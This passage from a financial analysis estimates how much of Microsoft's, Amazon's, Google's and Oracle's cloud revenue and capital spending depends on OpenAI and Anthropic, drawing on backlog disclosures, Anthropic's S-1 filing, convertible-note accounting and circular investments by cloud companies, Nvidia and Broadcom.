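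If OpenAI signed no large new contract with Microsoft after December, it had at most $281 billion left to buy, or 41% of Microsoft's June backlog. The backlog grew by only $51 billion between March and June, and Microsoft attributed all of that growth to customers other than frontier model companies. This suggests that OpenAI did not make a second $250 billion commitment in that period. CentrumXP could give the impression that it did, because it mentions the $250 billion commitment alongside an April 2026 contract change that allowed OpenAI to use Amazon's cloud.

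OpenAI's share of the backlog has therefore fallen from 45% to between 32% and 41%. It probably fell slightly further in the September quarter, when OpenAI used at most $10 billion of services and the total backlog barely changed, at $677 billion (Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*).

The 25% growth in Microsoft's backlog without OpenAI still includes Anthropic, which agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. If all of that was still in the backlog in June, growth without either lab was about 16% or 17%, and the two labs together made up between 37% and 46% of the backlog. Zitron's estimate that they account for at least half of the hyperscalers' backlog is therefore too high for Microsoft, though it could be right for the hyperscalers combined.

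### Why backlog is neither revenue nor cash

When a customer signs a five-year contract for $100 million, the supplier's backlog grows by $100 million that day. The supplier records revenue only as it delivers the service, perhaps $20 million a year, and receives cash when the customer pays.

Microsoft expected to record about 30% of its June backlog, or roughly $200 billion, as revenue within twelve months. That part had grown 37% in a year, while the part due later had grown 112%. So most of the increase in backlog is revenue Microsoft hopes to earn more than a year after June.

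Customers have prepaid very little of Microsoft's backlog. Microsoft reported $14.9 billion of unearned revenue, its term for deferred revenue, for Intelligent Cloud, the segment that then contained Azure. Even if all of that had come from OpenAI, it would have been less than 7% of OpenAI's part of the backlog.

Backlog also depends partly on judgement. In its report for the March quarter, Microsoft told investors that estimating it involves assessing "potential renegotiation of commitments". A contract that forbids cancellation gives the supplier a legal claim, but a customer that runs out of money may only be able to pay part of it. The supplier might prefer to accept a smaller contract, or one spread over a longer period, before the customer runs out of money.

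Cloud companies nevertheless have to build data centres based on these contracts, because construction takes years. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, rose from $196.6 billion in March 2026 to $329.1 billion in June. Some of these leases depended on conditions that had not yet been met. The leases last up to 20 years, while the backlog has an average duration of 2.3 years. If a lab does not renew its contract, Microsoft will still owe the rent and will need another customer for the capacity.

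Microsoft can reduce this risk by building data centres that suit many customers. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes Nadella saying in October 2025 that Microsoft did not want all its demand to be for "just one meter", meaning a single type of billed service. He said the company had turned down some business for this reason.

### What Anthropic could be paying Amazon and Google

Amazon and Alphabet do not disclose in their results announcements how much revenue comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's costs put a rough ceiling on the revenue that cloud providers get from it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost the lab $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, for a total of $12.1 billion.

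AWS had revenue of $35.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and Google Cloud had $17.7 billion. If neither shrank afterwards, AWS took in at least $71.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and Google Cloud at least $35.4 billion. If Anthropic had spent all of its $12.1 billion at one of them, it would have supplied at most 17% of AWS's revenue or 34% of Google Cloud's.

These two limits can't both be reached, because each assigns all of Anthropic's spending to one supplier. Anthropic accounted for at most 11% of the two businesses' combined revenue, and the true figure was lower because Anthropic also buys computing from other suppliers.

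| Cloud | Lab and period | Lower limit | Upper limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | OpenAI, July to September 2026 | 23% | 30% | The lower limit relies on press reports |
| AWS | Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Above zero | 17% | Leaves out OpenAI's spending and growth since June |
| Google Cloud | Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Above zero | 34% | Leaves out chip sales |

The limit for Google Cloud is the least reliable because of TPU sales. Google generally records the full revenue from these on delivery, while a lab that leases the chips spreads the cost over several years. Google's revenue from a lab could therefore exceed the lab's computing costs for the same period. If a finance company buys the chips and leases them to a lab, the finance company counts as Google's customer under the 10% rule. The lab might then support a large part of Google Cloud's growth without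 counting as a customer for those chips.

AWS also depends on Anthropic in a way that these limits don't measure, because it sells Anthropic's Claude models to other businesses through Bedrock. Those businesses pay Amazon, so the revenue doesn't come from Anthropic, but AWS could lose some of it if Claude became less popular.

Zitron's estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic supply at least 20% of cloud revenue at Google, Amazon and Microsoft is plausible for Azure but harder to establish for the three companies together. Their combined cloud revenue in the third quarter was $109.9 billion, so the labs would have to supply $22.0 billion. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft account for $10.0 billion. The other $12.0 billion would have to come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's purchases from Google and Amazon. Anthropic's computing costs were about $12 billion for the whole first half of the year, so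 its quarterly spending would have had to double within a few months unless chip sales or OpenAI made up much of the difference.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Press reports of Anthropic's commitments range from about $390 billion to $750 billion, mainly because they count different agreements.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least $389.9 billion | Cloud computing from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business |
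| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from all major partners, including Nscale and Lambda |
| Roughly $630 billion | Agreements in the prospectus, about 70% of them non-cancellable |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and leases of computing chips |

The first two totals differ by about $85 billion. Anthropic's contract with Nscale, a company that builds and rents out AI data centres, could account for over half of that difference. Cape Fear Advisors values the contract at up to $44.6 billion. Chip leases add up to $275 billion, which brings the sum to the highest total. The $630 billion figure would fit between the others if it included these leases at less than their maximum value. About $441 billion of the $630 billion would be non-cancellable, slightly less than the minimum for cloud computing alone.

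We can't learn much about each supplier's backlog from the commitments. Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion in September. Anthropic would make up 63% of that if Alphabet held everything Anthropic had promised to the four largest suppliers, apart from the $30 billion for Azure. The real share must be lower because Amazon and SpaceXAI hold some of the contracts.

Adding up suppliers' backlogs would also count some demand twice. Microsoft has agreed to pay Nscale up to $43.8 billion for computing capacity through 2033. If Microsoft rents that capacity to an AI lab, Microsoft's backlog includes the lab's contract and Nscale's backlog includes Microsoft's contract, although both contracts cover the same servers.

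Anthropic owes much of the money even if it doesn't use the computing. Kahn reports that many of its own customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that its backlog, the amount customers had promised to pay, was about $10.8 billion in June 2026. Anthropic had therefore promised its suppliers at least 44 times that amount. It has been offering lower prices to businesses that agree to multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

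### Oracle's greater dependence

Oracle sells databases and business software as well as cloud computing, and it is much smaller than the other cloud companies. Its backlog was almost as large as Microsoft's, at $664 billion at the end of August 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Oracle's revenue in its last financial year was $67.4 billion, so its backlog equals 9.9 years of revenue, compared with about two years at Microsoft.

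In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. Spread evenly, that is $60 billion a year, about as much as Oracle's total revenue in its last financial year. Unless Oracle's other business also grows quickly, OpenAI would provide about half of its revenue, compared with roughly 10% of Microsoft's.

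Investors seem to treat Oracle as dependent on OpenAI. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the $70 billion or so that had circulated a few weeks earlier. Oracle's shares fell 6% during the day. The higher figure included sales through cloud partners, which investors had added to make it comparable with Anthropic's. Cape Fear Advisors says only that share prices fell after the report, not that the report caused the fall.

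### Whether demand rests on two buyers

Concern about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is reasonable. OpenAI accounted for at least 70% of the increase in Microsoft's backlog over the latest financial year, and probably about half of Azure's growth in the latest quarter. But Zitron goes too far in concluding from the OpenAI disclosure that Microsoft has spent $270 billion "to prop up a single client". That figure covers all of Microsoft's capital spending since the start of 2022, including equipment for office software and for other customers, who supplied at least 76% of Azure's revenue in the latest financial year.

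Microsoft replies that its other business is growing too. In the June quarter, its new commercial contracts grew 10% including OpenAI and 18% excluding it. It also had more than 30 million paid users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and revenue from Foundry, its service for building AI applications, had more than doubled in a year. These customers span many industries, although some use Foundry to buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

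The estimate that Azure's revenue from customers other than OpenAI grew by about 28% supports parts of both arguments. If OpenAI's payments stayed at $10 billion a quarter and other customers' payments kept growing at that rate, Azure's growth would fall from 48% to about 19%. If OpenAI stopped paying altogether, Azure would lose up to 30% of its revenue and need about a year and a half to recover it.

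## How much of the labs' computing bills investors pay

OpenAI supplies up to 30% of Azure's revenue, but part of that money comes from people who pay for ChatGPT. Investors only have to cover the costs that a lab's customers don't. Anthropic needed investors for at least a third of its computing bill in 2025, but its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. OpenAI still relies on outside capital for more than half of its spending.

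### The calculation

Suppose a lab receives R from its customers in a year, pays C for computing, and pays O for everything else, such as salaries and marketing. If C + O is greater than R, the lab has to cover the difference with outside capital raised that year or earlier.

Yearly draw on outside capital = max(0, C + O − R)

The "max" sets the draw to zero when customers' payments cover all the costs. Investors' share of the computing bill is at most the draw divided by C, capped at 100%. It reaches that maximum if the lab spends its customers' money on salaries and other costs first. If the lab spends that money on computing first, investors pay only C − R of the bill, the least they could have paid.

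A lab keeps money from all sources in the same bank accounts, so nobody can say which dollar paid which bill. If we assume the lab pays every bill from the same mix of money, a reasonable middle estimate of investors' share is the draw divided by C + O.

The young lab in the first section received $8 million from users and paid $20 million for computing. If its other costs were $10 million, it drew $22 million from investors. Investors therefore paid between 60% and 100% of the computing bill, with a middle estimate of 73%.

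The outside funding the labs draw on includes venture capital, loans, and money from the hyperscalers themselves, so treating all of it as venture capital favours the subsidy claim.

### Anthropic's revenue and computing costs

Until recently, this calculation relied on leaks for both labs. Anthropic's figures are now available in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November to add third-quarter results.

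The 2024 and 2025 costs below come from a Reuters account of the draft, reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The revenue figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Computing costs for the two quarters are calculated from the second-quarter ratio and the half-year total of $8.9 billion in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Other costs are calculated by subtraction.

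| Anthropic ($ billions) | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.4 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 2.4 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Other operating costs | 0.9 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Operating income | −3.0 | −8.1 | −1.7 | 1.0 |
| Compute efficiency ratio | 0.16 | 0.63 | 1.4 | 2.08 |
| Investors' share of computing, least | 84% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
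| Investors' share, middle estimate | 89% | 64% | 26% | 0% |
| Investors' share, most | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |

The compute efficiency ratio, Anthropic's own measure, divides revenue by the cost of computing and infrastructure for both training and serving customers. It is R ÷ C in the formula. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported the second-quarter figure of 2.08, which means Anthropic had $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, up from about 40 cents in the first quarter of 2025.

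When the ratio is below 1, customers' payments wouldn't cover the computing bill even if the lab had no other costs. Investors must then pay a share of the bill equal to at least 1 minus the ratio. A lab with a ratio above 1 may still need investors' money because it has other costs. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's other costs were about 91 cents for each dollar of computing, so it needed a ratio of about 1.91 to break even. Its actual ratio was slightly higher.

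The $8.9 billion is well below $12.1 billion, the sum of Kahn's figures for serving customers and for research. The smaller total fits the quarterly ratios, so Kahn's research figure may include costs other than computing. The limits in the previous section used the larger total. With $8.9 billion, Anthropic would have supplied at most 13% of AWS's revenue in the first half of 2026, or at most 25% of Google Cloud's.

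### From operating loss to cash

The table uses accounting costs, but the formula requires cash flows. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, yet its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. After it spent $482 million on property and equipment, its free cash flow was about $3.4 billion, so its draw on outside capital was zero.

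Two items can explain most of the gap between Anthropic's loss and its operating cash flow. The company paid staff $2.2 billion in shares, which used no cash. It also seems to have earned about $1.1 billion from other sources, probably interest on its reserves. US rules count interest received as operating cash, so interest on investors' money would have added a little to that figure. The other $1.3 billion or so came from smaller non-cash costs and the timing of payments.

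The same adjustment lowers the estimate for 2025. In the first half of that year, Anthropic's operating loss was $2.1 billion, but its operations used only $1.5 billion of cash. If cash use was the same proportion of the loss for the whole year, operations used $5.7 billion instead of $8.1 billion, and investors paid at most 77% of the computing bill.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

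Excluding those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is a profit of about $2.5 billion, so customers' payments probably still covered the computing bill. It is less certain that they also covered Anthropic's equipment purchases, since it had begun to buy chips for data centres that others operate.

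Future calculations will also have to allow for leases. Anthropic has agreed to about $161 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom, which designs chips with Google. If these are finance leases, operating cash flow will exclude most of the payments, so the excluded amount should be added to C.

### Why the $80.7 billion net loss is mostly not a cost

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Using this figure in the formula would suggest that investors paid the whole computing bill many times over.

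Rijo reports that $72.4 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a start-up $10 million through a note that will convert into 1% of the company. If the company's value rises from $1 billion to $5 billion, the note becomes worth $50 million. The company has to record the extra $40 million as a loss, although it has paid out no money. When the note converts, the investor receives shares instead of repayment.

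Existing shareholders bear the cost of the rise in value by owning a smaller part of a more valuable company. None of that cost is spending on servers. Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion of expense to similar accounting for agreements to buy notes. Together, the two items slightly exceed the net loss.

Likewise, about $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss in 2025 was an accounting charge of this kind. The company had a further net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, again mostly from notes.

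### Money raised and money still held

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, only $9.4 billion less. It has spent little of its investors' money, but its costs since the start of 2024 add up to about $33 billion. Mowshowitz's (2026) conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company "has spent very little money" is therefore not quite accurate.

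Press figures for these amounts differ. Tully gives $122 billion of cash and short-term investments. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private investment, wrote before the public filing that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital. We can check the cash figure by adding the reported flows to the balance at the end of 2025.

| Anthropic | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, end of 2025 | 20.3 |
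| Raised from investors and lenders, January to June 2026 | 110.8 |
| Free cash flow, January to June 2026 | 3.4 |
| **Expected balance, end of June 2026** | **134.5** |

This is within $3 billion of $131.7 billion, and longer-term investments could account for the difference. Tully's figure would leave more than $12 billion unexplained. PitchBook's figure is plausible for money raised but not for money spent, because Anthropic held more than that amount at the end of June.

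The flows also suggest that Anthropic had used about $10 billion of investors' money by the end of 2025, before it started to cover its own costs. Of the $141.1 billion it raised in total, $110.8 billion came in the first half of 2026, so it had raised about $30.3 billion before then. It still had $20.3 billion of that at the end of 2025. The roughly $10 billion it had used is less than its combined operating losses for 2024 and 2025, which were $11 billion.

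Most of the venture money that Anthropic raised had therefore not reached any cloud company by mid-2026. This weakens any estimate of the subsidy based on the amount raised, including the first section's rough ceiling of a fifth of hyperscaler capex.

Anthropic is holding the money because it expects to need it. According to the November amendment, its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, mostly for computing. Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company would have to grow its annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. If growth slows, Anthropic could start drawing on its reserves again.

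### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company received $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Press reports that it raised more than $100 billion are correct only if they include this private sale.

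Money from the public offering is outside capital but not venture capital. If Anthropic uses it to pay for servers in 2027, pension funds and other buyers of listed shares will cover the shortfall. The cloud companies would face much the same risk, but it would depend on the stock market instead of venture funds.

Anthropic also still has the money it raised as a private company. Adding the new $117.6 billion to June's balance gives about $249 billion, of which 37% came from the public offering. If the company drew on this pool, no one could tell whether it was spending money from venture investors or from the public offering, so a proportional split is the fairest assumption.

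### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December 2026, so its figures are less reliable. Of the amounts below, only its payments to Microsoft come from a public filing.

| OpenAI | $ billions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 13.1 | Press reports |
| Total spending, 2025 | 34 | Financial Times report |
| Payments to Microsoft, year to June 2026 | 24.1 | Microsoft's annual report |
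| Revenue, January to March 2026 | 5.7 | Documents for shareholders, reported by The Information |
| Cash burn, January to March 2026 | 3.7 | The same documents |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | 10 | Press reports |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | 13.5 | Financial Times report |
| Revenue, 2026 forecast | 35 | Press reports of OpenAI's forecast |
| Cash burn, 2026 forecast | 45 | People familiar with OpenAI's finances, cited by The Information |

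The 2025 revenue comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and the spending from Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). The first-quarter figures come from 龙's *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (2026). Dina collected the third-quarter and full-year figures in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026).

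In 2025, OpenAI spent about $21 billion more than it earned in revenue. Zitron says it spent $17.2 billion on Azure, which would make its computing bill at least that much. If C is $17.2 billion, investors paid at least 24% of the bill and possibly all of it. The middle estimate is 62%, close to Anthropic's 64% for the same year.

The shares that investors pay at the two labs then diverged. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and cash burn of $45 billion. Cash burn is the amount by which cash spending exceeds cash receipts, so it measures how much of investors' money the company uses. Revenue and cash burn add up to total spending of about $80 billion, and the middle estimate is that investors would pay 56% of every bill, including computing.

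The limits depend on how much of the $80 billion went on computing, which these reports do not break out.

| Assumed computing bill, 2026 ($ billions) | Investors' share, least | Investors' share, most |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13% | 100% |
| 50 | 30% | 90% |
| 60 | 42% | 75% |

OpenAI's need for outside money rose sharply during the year. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, and the forecast implies an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three. Operating losses are a poor measure of this need. OpenAI's first-quarter operating loss was $9.3 billion, two and a half times its cash burn, partly because it paid staff more than $2.3 billion in shares. Unpaid bills, such as the $6.0 billion it owed Microsoft in June, can also widen this gap.

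In June, according to 龙's article, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. By December, it expected to burn $45 billion and $40 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The two-year total rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so most of the change is spending that OpenAI brought forward or income it now expects later.

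The forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue will triple to about $105 billion. If it does, investors' share of the computing bills will fall to about 28% on the middle estimate. If revenue only doubles while spending stays the same, the draw will be $75 billion and investors' share will be 52%.

OpenAI's longer-term plans also assume that customers will take over most of the bill. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation to investors in which OpenAI projected $278 billion of cash burn from 2026 to 2030 and $856 billion of spending on computing. If the computing total covers the same years, investors would pay at most 32% of it.

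OpenAI has less room for error than Anthropic. It had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. If it burns another $41 billion by December and raises nothing, it will have about $32 billion left, less than it expects to burn in 2027. It was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round in December. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

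### Sales through cloud partners

The two labs' revenues are hard to compare because, as Cape Fear Advisors noted, only Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its annualised figure. Amazon and Google resell Anthropic's models, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic can report these sales gross, recording the full price as revenue and the fee as a cost, or net, recording only what it receives.

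Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) argued that gross reporting inflates Anthropic's headline revenue compared with that of companies that report net.

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company that keeps $20. The lab spends $50 on computing and $10 on everything else.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($) | 100 | 80 |
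| Partner's fee ($) | 20 | 0 |
| Computing ($) | 50 | 50 |
| Other costs ($) | 10 | 10 |
| Left over ($) | 20 | 20 |
| Compute efficiency ratio | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The choice between gross and net reporting does not affect the draw, because gross reporting adds the same $20 to R and to O. It does change the compute efficiency ratio, and therefore the smallest share of the computing bill that investors could have paid. If half of Anthropic's 2025 sales had gone through partners that kept 20%, net revenue would have been $4.1 billion instead of $4.6 billion, and that smallest share would have been 44% instead of 37%.

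Gross reporting may make Anthropic look larger than OpenAI, but Anthropic's cash flow in 2026 would be the same under either method. The choice of method therefore cannot explain why Anthropic's operations produced cash while OpenAI's used it.

### A ceiling on investors' share of capital spending

We estimate how much of the hyperscalers' capital spending the labs' investors could have covered. We add the two labs' yearly draws, multiply the sum by the share of their computing that they buy from Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, and divide the result by the three companies' capital spending.

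Amazon spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment in the year to September 2026, and Alphabet spent $159.8 billion. Microsoft's cash purchases were at least $119.5 billion. That figure is too low because it includes July to September 2025 instead of April to June 2026, when Microsoft spent more. These figures add up to about $490 billion.

Amazon's and Alphabet's capex totalled $219.7 billion in 2025. Microsoft spent at an annual rate of $63 billion in the nine months to March 2025, and its spending was rising, so the three companies' total was at least $283 billion. Understating capex makes the ceiling too high, which again favours the subsidy claim.

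| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draw, up to its computing bill ($ billions) | 7.3 | 0 |
| OpenAI's draw ($ billions) | 21 | 45 |
| Capex of the three companies, at least ($ billions) | 283 | 490 |
| Ceiling if the labs buy all their computing from the three | 10% | 9% |
| Ceiling if they buy three-quarters from them | 7% | 7% |
| Ceiling if they buy half from them | 5% | 5% |

The 2026 column combines OpenAI's forecast for the calendar year with capex for the year to September. It assumes that Anthropic draws nothing, as in the first half.

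OpenAI's contracts give some idea of which row is realistic. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had committed to buy about $665 billion of computing from cloud companies, according to 龙. Microsoft held roughly $281 billion of that, or 42%. Oracle's contract, reported at about $300 billion, is another 45%. Amazon and Google can hold at most the remaining 13%, so the three hyperscalers' share is between 42% and 55%. Their share of OpenAI's current spending is probably higher, because Oracle's revenue is still too small for OpenAI to be paying it at the contract's full rate.

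Even these ceilings are too high, because part of what a lab pays a cloud company covers running costs. At AWS in 2025, operating income plus depreciation was 52% of revenue, so about half of each dollar was left for equipment and taxes. If the same was true of OpenAI's payments, its investors could have funded 2% to 5% of the three companies' capex in 2026.

Anthropic had used about $10 billion of outside capital in total by the end of 2025, roughly what the three companies spent on property and equipment in a week in 2026.

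Investors matter more to cloud revenue than to capex. OpenAI accounted for 23% to 30% of Azure's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's operating costs were about $23.5 billion and its revenue was $10 billion, so investors covered about 57% of its costs on the middle estimate. That implies 13% to 17% of Azure's revenue came from OpenAI's investors.

### Customers that spend venture money

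The calculation so far treats all customer payments to a lab as ordinary revenue. But some customers are start-ups that rely on venture capital, so some of that revenue is venture money that the formula does not count as such.

The same formula applies to the labs' customers. Suppose a start-up sells a programming assistant built on a lab's model. It receives $6 million from its users, pays the lab $8 million and spends $4 million on other things. Its draw is $6 million, so between $2 million and $6 million of its payment to the lab was venture money, with a middle estimate of $4 million. Counting the full $8 million would overstate the venture money, because the start-up's users paid for part of it.

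Anthropic's published customer figures do not show how much of its revenue comes from start-ups that depend on investors. It had more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 that spent more than $10 million. Reuters reported that two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. The estimate for 2025 would change considerably depending on whether those two are start-ups that rely on investors or large companies that do not.

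Anthropic's free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was 21% of its revenue. If more than 21% of its customers' payments came from venture capital, Anthropic would have needed outside capital without that money, and it would appear independent of investors partly because its customers relied on them.

The highest ceiling on venture money's share of the three hyperscalers' 2026 capex would also rise, from 9% to 12%, if a fifth of both labs' revenue was venture money and all of it went to those three companies. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was $35.3 billion, and OpenAI's forecast for 2026 is almost the same, so this would add about $14 billion to OpenAI's draw of $45 billion. For venture money to reach a fifth of capex this way, it would have to make up about three-quarters of what customers paid the two labs.

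## Cloud companies' own investments in the labs

Some of the outside capital that OpenAI and Anthropic spend comes from the companies that rent them servers. By June 2026, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, which was also paying Amazon for computing. Such circular financing can make a cloud business look less dependent on its parent's money than it is.

### How an investment comes back as revenue

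Suppose a cloud company pays $5 billion for shares in a lab. The lab spends all of it on the company's cloud services, which cost $3 billion to supply. The table leaves out tax and assumes that the company pays the $3 billion in cash that year. The last column shows the result if the company pays for the shares with $5 billion of computing credits instead of cash.

| The cloud company's accounts ($ billions) | Pays for the shares in cash | Pays in credits |
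|---|---|---|
| Segment revenue | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of supplying the services | −3 | −3 |
| **Segment operating income** | **2** | **2** |
| Free cash flow | 2 | −3 |
| Cash spent on the shares | −5 | 0 |
| **Change in total cash** | **−3** | **−3** |
| Recorded value of the stake | 5 | 5 |

In the cash version, free cash flow rises by $2 billion although the company ends up with $3 billion less cash. Free cash flow includes the lab's payment but not the purchase of shares. With credits, the lab pays no cash, so free cash flow falls by the cost of the services. The segment reports the same profit in both cases.

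Either way, the company has exchanged computing that cost it $3 billion for a stake recorded at $5 billion. If the lab fails, the company writes off the stake outside operating income, and the segment's $2 billion profit stays in the accounts.

US accounting rules do stop a cloud company from inflating its revenue by overpaying for a customer's shares. If it pays $5 billion for shares worth $4 billion, the extra $1 billion is in effect a discount for the customer, so the company has to deduct it from revenue. The best evidence that a price is fair is that unconnected investors paid it too. Amazon, for example, supplied only $5 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in its Series H round in 2026.

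### The main investments

The table separates money already paid from money that depends on later events, using the terms each side has announced or filed. Headlines often combine the two.

| Investor and lab | Paid or promised outright | Conditional or optional | What the lab agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, from 2019 | About $13 billion, partly in credits | None known | $250 billion of Azure services |
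| Amazon and Anthropic, from 2023 | $18 billion | $15 billion | At least $110 billion of AWS services |
| Alphabet and Anthropic, from 2023 | More than $13 billion | $30 billion | Chips and cloud services, with no separate figure in Alphabet's accounts |
| Microsoft and Anthropic, November 2025 | None known | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion of Azure capacity |
| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | $15 billion | $35 billion | $138 billion of AWS services |

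Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and made its largest commitment, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much of the total was cash and how much was Azure credits.

Amazon's terms with Anthropic are the best documented. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon bought $8 billion of convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, then made two $5 billion purchases of non-voting preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026. Another $15 billion is available under a financing facility. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic gains access to this money as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing, and the facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Anthropic can therefore draw money from Amazon as the servers it has to pay for become available.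 Its AWS commitment runs from May 2026 to April 2036 and averages $11 billion a year.

Court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights, and had invested more than $3 billion. Press reports in April 2026 said Google would invest a further $10 billion upfront and up to $30 billion later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contracts. Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price, and using it would reduce the funding still available. Google took part in the $26.0 billion private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing in November, but the amount it bought is not known.

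The announcement that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic also included Anthropic's commitment to spend $30 billion on Azure. OpenAI also agreed to buy more from Amazon when Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI, adding $100 billion over eight years to the $38 billion of AWS services it had agreed to buy in November 2025. In its latest results, Amazon reported another agreement with OpenAI and said it had added several OpenAI models to Bedrock.

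The conditional investments in the table total $85 billion, and those paid or promised outright total about $59 billion, although some of the conditional money may since have been paid. Where the table gives both an investment and a purchase commitment, the investor's maximum contribution is between 5% and 36% of what the lab agreed to buy from it, so the lab has to find the rest elsewhere.

### Nvidia and Broadcom

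Nvidia's investments follow the same pattern one step up the supply chain. Nvidia invests in a lab, the lab rents servers from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys Nvidia's chips. Because the cloud company pays Nvidia, Nvidia's accounts don't show that some of the money may have originally come from Nvidia.

In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. It later agreed to invest a smaller sum, $30 billion, in the funding round that OpenAI announced in February 2026. Nvidia also promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025, alongside Microsoft.

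Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is outside money for Microsoft, but Nvidia earned much of its cash by selling chips to Microsoft and the other hyperscalers. Some of the money OpenAI pays for Azure may therefore have come from the hyperscalers' earlier spending on data centres.

Rijo reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for quarterly fees on leased chips. Broadcom is therefore lending Anthropic the fees and taking the risk that Anthropic can't pay later. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so at 9% a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

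Cape Fear Advisors describes another arrangement, in which a financing company bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. The financing company pays Google, but the sale still depends on Anthropic's ability to pay its rent and on Broadcom's guarantee.

### How the stakes affect reported profit

A company that owns enough of another to influence it significantly, usually between 20% and 50%, generally accounts for its stake using the equity method. It records its share of the other company's profit or loss in its own results. If a lab loses $10 billion, an investor with a 27% stake records a $2.7 billion loss, even if it pays the lab nothing that year.

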